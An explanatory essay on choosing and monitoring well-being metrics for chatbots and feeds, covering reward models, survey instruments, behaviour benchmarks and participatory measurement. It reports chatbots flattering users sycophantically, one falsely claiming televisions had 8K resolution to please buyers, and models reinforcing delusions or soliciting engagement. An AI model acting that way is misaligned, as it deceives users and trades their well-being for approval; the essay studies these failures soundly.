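# Proxy metrics for well-being in AI systems: choosing, revising and monitoring them

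## What is a proxy metric for well-being, and why would an AI system need one?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly or soon enough to act on. Well-being, or how well a person's life is going for that person, is such a goal. A company may want its chatbot or social media feed to be good for the people who use it, but the software needs a number to work with, such as a count of clicks, a rating or a survey score. The choice of number matters because engineers and the training process will change the system until that number goes up.

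Suppose a company is about to train a chatbot and can choose between two signals: the thumbs-up button under each reply, or a short message, sent a month later, that asks users how they are doing. One user writes in every few days about a man she is dating, who is slow to answer her texts. The chatbot could tell her that he is probably busy and that she should stop worrying, or it could ask what she has noticed over the past few weeks and whether she has talked to him about it. The comforting reply will probably get the thumbs-up. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a similar case and point out that the comforting reply need not be wrong on any given day. But weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship. Her answer to the message a month later might reflect that delay, which ratings of individual replies never penalise.

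Experiments have found the same split. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Some people used a sycophantic version, built to agree with and flatter them without good reason. They rated its replies about 9% higher in quality than the other participants rated theirs, but were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. The live chat experiment recorded people's stated intentions, so we don't know who later apologised.

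*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how ratings change once people learn how a decision turned out. The researchers trained two shopping chatbots on feedback from a simulated customer, one with feedback given right after the conversation and the other with feedback given after the customer had seen how the purchase turned out. Then 200 human participants each shopped with one of the chatbots, looking for a product that met a set requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, without seeing the product details. Right after deciding, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 2.65 and the other 3.71, and the share of buyers who wanted to return the item was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. In one sample exchange, the chatbot trained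 on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Satisfaction with a purchase is much narrower than well-being, but the experiment isolates a reason immediate ratings can mislead, which is that people can only rate what they know at the time.

The later question also has a weakness. One conversation is a small part of anyone's month, so a company that relied on this signal alone would struggle to tell a good reply from a bad one. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chatbot models, about a personal problem or, in the control group, about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later, so following people up is feasible, at least with a recruited panel. By then the well-being of the two groups no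 longer differed.

### How recommenders and chatbots are optimised

A recommender system decides which posts, videos or products to show a user, and in what order. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

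score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The choice of weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A provocative political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so it ranks first. If likes and replies counted equally, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.11 to the political post's 0.07.

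Twitter, now X, was the first major social media platform to publish its ranking formula (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*). X released newer ranking code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). A model derived from the chatbot Grok now predicts engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, replies and time spent, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. Adding a term for well-being to the score would require predicting how each post would affect the user's life.

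Chatbots are scored during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has learned to produce text, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot score every response by hand, so developers commonly use a second model, called a reward model. Human raters compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. It can then score responses that no rater has seen. OpenAI combines several such signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. As with the feed, the weight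 given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

Before a wider release, companies usually run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The test is needed because it is hard to tell a change's effect from scores alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the two- to fourfold boost Twitter's formula gave to paying subscribers' posts need not have doubled anyone's audience, since users react to what they see and the system reacts to them, and that only an A/B test could measure the result. But an A/B test compares only the outcomes that someone has chosen to record, and only while it runs. In its tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

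AI systems need a proxy for well-being as much because of timing as because the goal is vague. A feed has to score each post before the user sees it, and a chatbot in training needs a score for each response. But well-being changes over weeks and for many other reasons, and few users ever report it. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem: when the outcome arrives late and rarely, nobody can tell which of many replies contributed to it, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

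### What the number is supposed to stand for

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, and each would send the person doing the measuring somewhere different.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience. A hedonist would sample how people feel from moment to moment and give the comforting reply some credit for the relief it brings.

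According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On this view, choices and ratings seem to be good evidence of well-being, except when a passing want (another hour of scrolling) conflicts with one the person cares about more (a night's sleep). Someone then has to decide which want counts.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, measuring well-being requires finding out more than how people feel, such as how they sleep and whether they still see their friends.

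Anderson and colleagues don't pick a theory and use the disagreement only to argue that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide. This seems right, since a thumbs-up records approval of one reply, not a person's mood over a month, whether she gets what she most wants, or her health. The choice of theory starts to matter for measures that go beyond immediate satisfaction. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect assistants to influence "who we want to be and to become". If they are right, an assistant could score well on a desire-based measure by changing what its users want, and a measure based on an objective list might be the only one of the three to show a loss.

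### Goal, indicator, proxy, objective function

Discussions of metrics often treat four different things as one. The table shows each one for the chatbot and for a gig-work platform that distributes jobs among drivers.

| | Chatbot | Gig-work platform |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's life goes well for her | Drivers have a secure livelihood |
| Indicator | Her answer, a month later, to a question about her life | How much drivers' weekly income swings |
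| Proxy that the system can compute | A model's prediction of that answer from the conversation so far | The forecast swing in income under a given way of sharing out jobs |
| Objective function | The code that adds this prediction to the other reward signals | The code that picks an allocation, with a penalty for the forecast swing |

The indicator is evidence about the goal, collected from people. The computed proxy is a figure that the system can calculate for every option it considers. Both stand in for the goal, and people call both of them proxies, which causes confusion. The objective function is the code that combines everything the designers care about into a single score for each output, and it is the only one of the four that the system optimises.

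Errors can enter at each step. A user may report that she is satisfied only because she has stopped expecting much. The model may predict her answer poorly. Even an accurate prediction may have no effect if the engineers give it a tiny weight relative to engagement. Someone who hears that a company "optimises for well-being" should ask whether the change is in users' well-being, their reported satisfaction, the model's predictions or the system's behaviour.

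The proxy that is easiest to compute is often a weak one. A company's logs already show how long each person spends with a chatbot, but the company has to ask people whether that use feels deliberate or compulsive. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users of the chatbot Claude, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. This association may not be causal, but it is evidence against using hours of use as a proxy. Anderson and colleagues suggest proxies based on the content of a reply, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's point of view. A system can score this immediately, but psychologists would have to check that the score predicts something about the user's life before anyone relied on it.

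### Targets and monitors

An optimisation target is a metric that a system or team is trying to raise. A monitoring metric is one that people watch without trying to raise it, so they can notice when the target is misleading. The same metric can serve either purpose. For example, the share of replies that get a thumbs-up is a monitoring metric when people only track it on a dashboard, but it becomes a target once engineers include it in the reward. It then tends to become less useful as a measure, which is known as Goodhart's law.

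A metric can be a target without appearing in any code. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes how YouTube's managers aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day. Engineers looked for changes that might increase watch time by as little as 0.2%, and they found around 150 in 2016 alone.

The sycophancy problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 came partly from having no independent monitor. An update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals, and the new model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company blames the combined effect of several changes, not the thumbs data alone. The A/B test before launch had looked good, but thumbs ratings were among the outcomes it compared, so OpenAI was checking the model partly against the kind of data it had just trained on. A few expert testers had said that the model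 felt slightly off, but the release process included no sycophancy test that could have backed them up. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

Thumbs ratings are a doubtful warning sign of harm, even when nobody trains a model on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that these conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. When the distortion had actually occurred, ratings were below average if it affected values or actions, but still above average if it affected beliefs about reality.

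### Stray's five steps

The researcher Jonathan Stray proposed a way to fit these pieces together. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, wrote for the blog of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose funders include Facebook and Google. He generalised from what companies had already tried, above all Facebook's ranking of posts by predicted "meaningful social interactions". The procedure runs as follows:

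1. Select a well-being metric, perhaps from an existing framework. Stray thinks that the involvement of the people affected matters most here.
2. Define a proxy for which the company can collect data, which covers only the people whom the system affects, and which the system can estimate for hypothetical outputs.
3. Use the metric to judge the performance of the team that builds and runs the system.
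4. Perhaps translate it into code, for example by changing the objective function. The team may also find ways to improve the metric that involve no such change.
5. Keep re-evaluating the well-being metric, in case conditions change or it causes side effects of its own.

Step 2 is the technically hard one, because "hypothetical outputs" are posts that the feed has not shown and replies that the chatbot has not sent, and a national survey of life satisfaction provides no information about them. Step 3 is easier to overlook. A team that is accountable for a well-being metric can make changes that no ranking formula would produce, such as replacing the personalised feed with a chronological list. In his journal article later that year, Stray added a new first step, identifying the community that the system should serve, and called for transparency throughout.

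### The case for measuring at all

Many people will find it unsettling for a company to measure and manage how its users feel about their lives. Stray responds that large systems already optimise something, and that they affect people's lives whether or not anyone tracks the effects. A company that chooses not to measure well-being leaves its existing target in place. In the Partnership on AI post, he grants that attempts to optimise for happiness will go wrong, but says that "doing nothing is also a mistake".

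He concedes to critics that even well-meaning designers face "technocratic and paternalistic traps", and that nobody knows how to ask a billion users which metric they would prefer. He calls the practice social engineering at scale, with all the problems of both large AI systems and public policy.

Stray thinks users need controls that let them decide what is good for them, but that these controls are not enough. Most people never change the default settings, so someone still has to choose good defaults, and choices that suit each person separately can add up to a bad result for a community. Anderson and colleagues rely more on consent. They want providers to offer a well-being mode that users opt into, that briefly explains why it disagrees with them, and that they can overrule or switch off. They accept that labels and defaults would still steer people, and want auditors to examine those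 too.

Stray's argument is stronger for monitoring well-being than for optimising it. If a system already affects millions of lives, its operator has good reason to find out how, and failing to measure those effects doesn't protect anyone from paternalism. Putting a well-being metric into the objective function also assumes that optimising for it would do more good than optimising for the target it replaces, which depends on the particular metric. Stray seems to recognise that this is a further step, since he says that his point is "not so much that one should use AI to optimize for well-being".

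## Which measures of well-being exist, and how good are they?

Psychologists and national statistical offices have measured well-being for decades, mostly by asking people about their lives. Their instruments range from a single question to dashboards that combine surveys with official statistics. AI researchers have recently added a different kind of measure, which scores a chatbot's behavior and doesn't require real users.

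### Questions about life as a whole

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first published guidelines on measuring well-being by survey in 2013 and released the newest edition in 2025. Its main question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. The polling company Gallup asks people to picture a ladder with their best possible life at the top and say which step they are on. Ed Diener and colleagues published the longer Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. People rate how far they agree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal".

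These questions let each person, rather than the researcher, decide what matters in her life. But as with the month-later message to chatbot users, the answers reveal little about causes. *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of tracing a change in well-being to a particular system or one of its features as one of the main obstacles to designing AI for well-being.

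### Samples of feelings

A hedonist would say that how a person feels during her life matters more than how she judges it. Experience sampling measures feelings by asking people about them at random moments. In a 2010 study by Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert, 2,250 adults answered questions on their phones such as "How are you feeling right now?", using a slider from very bad to very good. They also recorded what they were doing, so the researchers could compare the same person's feelings during different activities. An AI company could compare people's feelings just after using a chatbot with their feelings during the rest of the day, but the chatbot might not be the cause of any difference, because people may turn to it when they already feel low.

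Constant prompts are a burden for participants. The Day Reconstruction Method is cheaper and avoids interrupting people, but it relies on memory. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with 909 working women in Texas.

### Scales with several parts

The PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, has 23 questions with answers from 0 to 10. Fifteen of them cover five parts of well-being: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here is a psychological state, not use of a product. One of the questions about it is "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" The other eight questions cover negative emotion, loneliness, health and overall happiness.

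The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele instead divides flourishing into six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, character, relationships and finances. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) build on his list to propose measures of success for AI. They warn against combining the areas in a way that lets a gain in one hide a serious loss in another. For example, if a companion chatbot made its users happier but lonelier by equal amounts, the average would not change.

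The parts of the PERMA Profiler may not measure separate things. Fallon Goodman and colleagues compared the Profiler with older measures of life satisfaction and feelings in 517 adults. After they allowed for measurement error, the Profiler and the older measures correlated at 0.98, where 1 would mean they ranked everyone identically. Martin Seligman, who devised the PERMA theory, replied that its five parts are the building blocks of well-being, not a rival kind of it. In his view, the separate scores can still help a designer see what to change, even if the total adds little to a good life-satisfaction scale.

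### Dashboards of indicators

A dashboard combines survey answers with measures that don't rely on introspection, such as income, air quality and life expectancy. The OECD's well-being framework covers people's current living conditions and quality of life, and the natural, economic, human and social resources that will sustain both in the future.

IEEE, a professional body that writes technical standards, applied this approach to AI in its standard 7010-2020. The standard has twelve domains, among them life satisfaction, feelings, community, health, work and government. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment*, summarise its impact assessment as a cycle of four steps. They also describe an imaginary company that is building an assistant to suggest games, stories and online content to parents and their children, which helps to show what the steps involve:

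1. The developers analyse whom the system could affect and how, and test their analysis with users and others. The company consults parents, nurseries, regulators, local government and civil society groups. It hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children.
2. They choose indicators for those effects and assemble them into a dashboard. Here it might include hours that parents and children spend together, the children's screen time and the parents' life satisfaction.
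3. They plan how to collect the data, and collect it. A baseline from before the launch makes later figures much easier to interpret.
4. They analyse the results and use them to improve the system, then go round again, adding indicators for effects that nobody had foreseen.

The standard is a recommended practice, so it has no pass mark. A dashboard alone also cannot show that the assistant caused a change in family life. For this, Havrda and Rakova turn to policy evaluation methods, such as randomised trials or comparisons of how things changed in places with and without the system.

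### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and reported in 2008 that answers to a life-satisfaction question correlated at 0.59 between the interviews. Feelings reported through the Day Reconstruction Method correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.64. Diener's five-statement scale reached 0.82 over two months in its original study, partly because errors in individual answers tend to cancel out when a scale combines several answers.

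Psychologists usually treat an answer as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as a ratio:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed answers

Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose life satisfaction has a true correlation of 0.50 with sleep, and a researcher measures sleep perfectly but life satisfaction with a reliability of 0.59. She should expect a correlation of about 0.50 × √0.59 = 0.38. Error of this size makes one user's score a poor guide to that user's life satisfaction, but it matters much less for averages over many users. In an A/B test with 10,000 respondents per version, whose answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between versions is only about 0.03 points.

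Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Nobody can check a measure against a person's true well-being, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers test whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, differs from measures of other things, and changes after events that should affect it. Life-satisfaction answers pass many of these checks. For example, people report lower life satisfaction after losing a job or a spouse. A 2009 meta-analysis by Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack also found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own well-being and ratings by those who know them.

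A measure can be reliable without being valid. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, based on yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had smiled or laughed a lot. Killingsworth sampled feelings on a continuous slider and found no such plateau. The two sides re-examined the data together and concluded in 2023 that most people had answered yes to the positive questions, so the measure could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy. It had in effect measured unhappiness, and in the slider data the plateau appeared only among the least happy people. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because it reduces random error but not systematic error.

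Ruan and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI companions. A loneliness scale may be a valid measure of loneliness and still miss damage to someone's social life. A user who talks to a chatbot every evening might feel less lonely while getting out of practice at being with other people.

### How far can self-reports be trusted?

One person's 7 on a rating scale may be another's 9, because some people never give top marks. The steps between points may also be unequal, which can change which group has the higher average. Suppose everyone in one group answers 7, while half of another group answers 5 and half answers 8. The first group has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 were four times as big as the others, each 8 should count as 11, and the second group would have the higher average, 8 against 7. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that stretching the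 scale could reverse many well-known findings of happiness research.

Both objections have decent replies. On the first, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues propose having everyone rate the same things, such as a written description of someone's life, and using the answers to adjust for each person's scoring habits. On the second, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that the less satisfied people said they were with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later. The relationship was close to a straight line, which is hard to explain if the steps on the scale differ wildly in size. In an A/B test, random assignment also spreads people who tend to give high or low scores evenly across the versions. This doesn't help if the product itself changes how people use the scale, as a chatbot might if it persuaded its users to expect less from life.

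Another objection is that people adapt. If someone gets used to illness or poverty and reports being content, the survey may miss a real loss. In a classic 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, 22 lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, a comparison group at 3.82 and 29 people paralysed in accidents at 2.96. Writers often cite the study as proof that people return to their old level of happiness whatever happens, but these figures don't show that. Richard Lucas later used two national panels to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little.

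So adaptation is incomplete, and surveys can detect lasting harm. When people do adapt, whether their answers overstate their well-being depends on what well-being is. A hedonist can accept that someone who has lost her health or freedom but feels fine again is fine. On an objective-list theory, she is still worse off for the loss, so a satisfaction survey needs to be supplemented with a dashboard of objective indicators.

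Some results make mood and question order look like the most damaging problem for life-satisfaction scores. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found in 1983 that people reported higher life satisfaction when an interviewer phoned on a sunny day than on a rainy one. Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The answers correlated at −0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. If results like these were typical, a life-satisfaction score would mostly reflect whatever was on the person's mind when they answered.

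Larger studies suggest that passing circumstances usually have little effect on how people rate their lives. Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable effect of the day's weather in answers from more than a million Americans over five years. Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled studies of question order and found that its effects were usually small. But Deaton reported in 2012 that Americans who had just answered political questions placed themselves markedly lower on Gallup's ladder, an effect almost as large as losing a job. Most of the effect disappeared once Gallup put a transition question in between. A company that surveys its users should therefore keep the wording and order of its questions the same. If it is comparing two versions of a chatbot, it should not ask about life as a whole seconds after a conversation ends, because the versions may have left people in different moods.

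### Scoring the AI instead of the person

Surveys detect harm only after it has reached someone. A behaviour test avoids this by giving a chatbot realistic conversations and checking its replies for behaviours that experts consider good or bad for users. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published such a test, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users in crisis. It scored 14 behaviours, half of which have a clinically well-understood effect on people in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. As well as emergencies, it covers everyday matters such as stress or a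 difficult relationship, where it is less obvious what a good reply is.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues in October 2026, is the broadest test so far. Its 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks, cover psychological, physical and social life. Each metric is a single observable behaviour, labelled positive or negative. A model passes each of the 460 positive metrics by showing the behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and each of the 349 negative metrics by avoiding it, such as not making value judgments on the user's behalf.

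An AI model writes three situations for each metric, each in a teenage and an adult version. Another model then plays the user in a six-turn conversation, with the hidden aim of getting the chatbot to fail. In one scenario, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course wants the chatbot to decide. At the third turn, she might mention an enrolment deadline to test whether the chatbot still helps her weigh the options herself. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred. Six scenarios for each of 809 metrics, run on ten chatbots, make 48,540 conversations.

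In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. Learning was the weakest area, with pass rates of 45.9% for showing desirable behaviour and 16.3% for avoiding harmful behaviour, often because a chatbot did a student's analysis for her. On physical health the figures were 72.9% and 34.9%, since chatbots gave useful information but also offered diagnoses and recommended medication. In emotional conversations they often encouraged healthy coping, but they avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. Some failures appeared late in a conversation. One chatbot gave a balanced framework for deciding about a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when pressed for a definite answer.

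### How good is the AI judge?

A test this large depends on the judge, so the researchers checked it in several ways. To measure reliability, they had it judge the same conversations three times, and all three verdicts agreed in 82.5% of cases. To measure validity, they collected 297 ratings across 18 of the metrics from outside experts in psychology, communication and human-AI interaction, and the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases.

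Some agreement would occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies a chance agreement of about 50%, so the judge got two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is respectable, but the experts did not agree much with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, suggested an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. When experts are this divided, matching their majority is weak evidence that the judge is right, and the disagreement may come from how the behaviour is defined. MIT Media Lab says that several definitions remain under review.

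AI judges did worse in *CounselBench*, which collected 2,000 expert evaluations of answers to mental health questions. They overrated the answers and missed safety concerns that human experts had raised. ImpactBench at least publishes its checks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks, of which only 16.0% included any statistical testing and 21.7% did not define what they claimed to measure.

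Rankings also depend on how much weight each metric gets. Suppose one chatbot passes 80% of the metrics for helpful behaviour and 45% of those for avoiding harm, while another passes 70% and 60%. With equal weights, the second wins by 65 to 62.5. If helpful behaviour counts three times as much as avoiding harm, the first wins by 71.25 to 67.5. In ImpactBench's own results, changing the weights didn't alter the broad groupings of models, but some models next to each other in the ranking swapped places. The weight on avoiding harm is especially important because the models differed more on it than on being helpful. In another version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give a spread of 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful.

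MIT Media Lab says its *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* imposes no single weighting and names no best model. But each sample "nutrition label" on the project's home page has an overall letter grade, which requires weighting. The next section covers who should set the weights.

### From behaviour to users' lives

An ImpactBench score shows how consistently a model behaves in a certain way under pressure from a simulated user. It is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, or for noticing that an update has made one worse. MIT Media Lab says the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, where most people aren't trying to make a chatbot fail. The tests also use models that lack the memory, instructions and safeguards of a finished product. These differences may matter less than expected, at least in a crisis. Transluce compared chatbot apps with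 the versions developers can access and found the apps generally no safer, apart from banners pointing to sources of help.

The larger gap is between a chatbot's behaviour and its users' well-being. Passing a metric for supporting users' agency does not show that anyone becomes more autonomous, as MIT Media Lab acknowledges. Some criteria are based on good evidence about people and others on expert opinion. A chatbot that ends its replies with an invitation to keep talking might make some users dependent and help others to open up, and tests with simulated users cannot show which effect it has on real ones. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who had used high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots and measure their well-being with the older instruments.

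Those instruments measure people's real lives, but van der Maden and colleagues point out that well-being changes too slowly for them to keep up with how rapidly companies optimise AI systems. A behaviour test can score a draft reply at once, but it is easier to game because a developer can train a chatbot directly on the published criteria. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

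| Family | Validity | Cost | Delay | Ease of gaming | Can it score an output nobody has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction questions | Good for how people judge their lives; poor at showing causes | Low | Weeks to months | Fairly hard, though a company can choose whom to ask and when | No, only through a model that predicts the answer |
| Repeated sampling of feelings | Good for feelings; misses goals and much of health | High, with many prompts per person | Minutes for one report, weeks for a pattern | Moderate, since quick comfort raises the score | No, only through a prediction |
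| Multi-part flourishing scales | Broad, but the parts overlap heavily | Moderate | Weeks to months | Fairly hard; easier if only the total counts | No, only through a prediction |
| Indicator dashboards | Broadest; hard to link to one system | High | Months to years | Hard to fake, easy to fill with flattering indicators | No; forecasts are possible for some indicators |
| Tests of AI behaviour | Fair for behaviour; largely unproven for users' lives | High to design, low to repeat | Minutes to days | Easy, if developers train on the criteria | Yes |

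## Who should decide what is measured?

Someone has to decide how much helpfulness should count against avoiding harm in a chatbot's overall grade, and whether to measure well-being by asking about life satisfaction, sampling people's moods or building a dashboard of indicators. Experiments can't settle either choice. Psychologists can say how reliable each measure of well-being is, but choosing one also requires a view on what makes a life go well. Companies and researchers usually take that view on other people's behalf, and Alexandrova and Fabian argue in *Democratising Measurement* that they often shouldn't.

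### The argument from thick concepts

Their argument has four steps:

1. Well-being is a "thick" concept, which means that it describes and evaluates at once.
2. A researcher who measures a thick concept can strip out the evaluation and use the word as a technical term, make the value judgement herself, or settle it through a legitimate political process.
3. When people will use the measure to change others' lives, a technical term evades the researcher's responsibility, and her own judgement risks imposing her values on people who don't share them.
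4. In such cases, the people affected should therefore help to define the concept and decide how to measure it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defines a thick concept as one where facts guide how people apply it, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values determine what it covers. Well-being fits this definition. A parent looks at how her child is behaving before saying that he is doing well, and does something about it if he isn't. She also needs some idea of what is good for children to decide what "doing well" includes. Some philosophers think the evaluation lies in how people use these words and not in their meaning, but the argument works either way, because a company that says its chatbot improves well-being is recommending the chatbot.

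The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended the technical approach by distinguishing between approving of something and reporting how far it meets an agreed definition. A vet can report that a dog is anaemic without making a value judgement, and a researcher can likewise report that life satisfaction averages 6.8, as long as she calls it life satisfaction. Once she calls it well-being and a company adjusts its product to raise it, someone has judged that people who are satisfied with their lives are living well.

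Advocates of life-satisfaction questions say their measure is already democratic, because respondents decide for themselves what matters. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether a number on a scale is a fair record of how they see their lives. A company could also let each user pick the metric that her chatbot or feed pursues, an option Alexandrova and Fabian don't discuss. But the company would still write the list of options and set the default, so it would make part of the judgement itself.

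The third step matters most. Economists in the UK found that mental illness was the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. A finding like this can redirect welfare spending, and officials might make therapy a condition of unemployment benefits. An unemployed person who thinks her main problem is a lack of money therefore has a stake in whether life satisfaction was the right thing to measure. Even if researchers chose their definition carefully, drawing on Bentham or Aristotle, Alexandrova and Fabian argue that this doesn't show it reflects the values of the people under study. But they accept technical terms in exploratory theoretical work, and they think researchers can rely on their own judgement when a result holds under any definition.

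A chatbot company has less power over people than a benefits office because its users can leave. This makes coercion less of a worry, but users still can't object to a metric they have never heard of, and a driver who depends on a gig-work platform for her income can't easily leave.

The last step is the most open to challenge. Someone could agree that researchers shouldn't decide alone and still prefer to leave the decision to an elected legislature or a regulator, which answers to everyone and not only to the people who took part. Alexandrova and Fabian think parliaments and elections are badly suited to the fine detail of measurement. They are surely right about the wording of a questionnaire, but less clearly right about the broad choice of what to count. A fair process can also produce a bad measure if participants agree on a question whose answers don't track anything.

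In their own proposal, they try to prevent this by keeping the experts involved. They define coproduction as members of the public, practitioners and researchers sharing power and responsibility for defining the concept and developing the measure. The group has to decide what the concept covers, how to represent it on a scale and how to collect the data. Everyone can comment on everything, but people who live with a problem tend to know most about what the concept should cover, researchers about theories and scales, and practitioners about whether a questionnaire will work in a busy office.

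### How Turn2us defined thriving

Turn2us is a UK charity that gives emergency grants and helps people claim welfare benefits. It wanted to know whether its work helped people in financial hardship to thrive, but the answers to standard well-being questions barely moved in response to what it did. It invited Alexandrova and Fabian to help develop something better, and the project went through four stages:

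1. The charity surveyed people who used its services about what thriving meant to them and what others misunderstood about it. Alexandrova and Fabian report 1,550 responses. People ranked a sense of purpose and freedom from anxiety above life satisfaction, and gave little importance to being in a good mood.
2. Four people who had lived with financial hardship, five members of staff and three academics formed a working group and interviewed one another. The academics looked for themes in the interviews, and the whole group then debated and revised them.
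3. The charity's board commented on a draft, and a larger group of people with experience of hardship examined it at a workshop. Most of their suggestions concerned the language and presentation.
4. The charity sent the final report back to its users with another survey. Only 17 people replied. On average, they gave it 4.06 out of 5 for how well it reflected their own experience.

The group pictured thriving as a tree. The roots and soil are what a person needs, such as secure housing, health and freedom from discrimination. The trunk and branches are the process of finding out what kind of life suits them, and the leaves are outcomes such as close relationships, independence and a sense of purpose. Participants hardly mentioned pleasure or life satisfaction. One woman said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband. Researchers call this problem adaptation.

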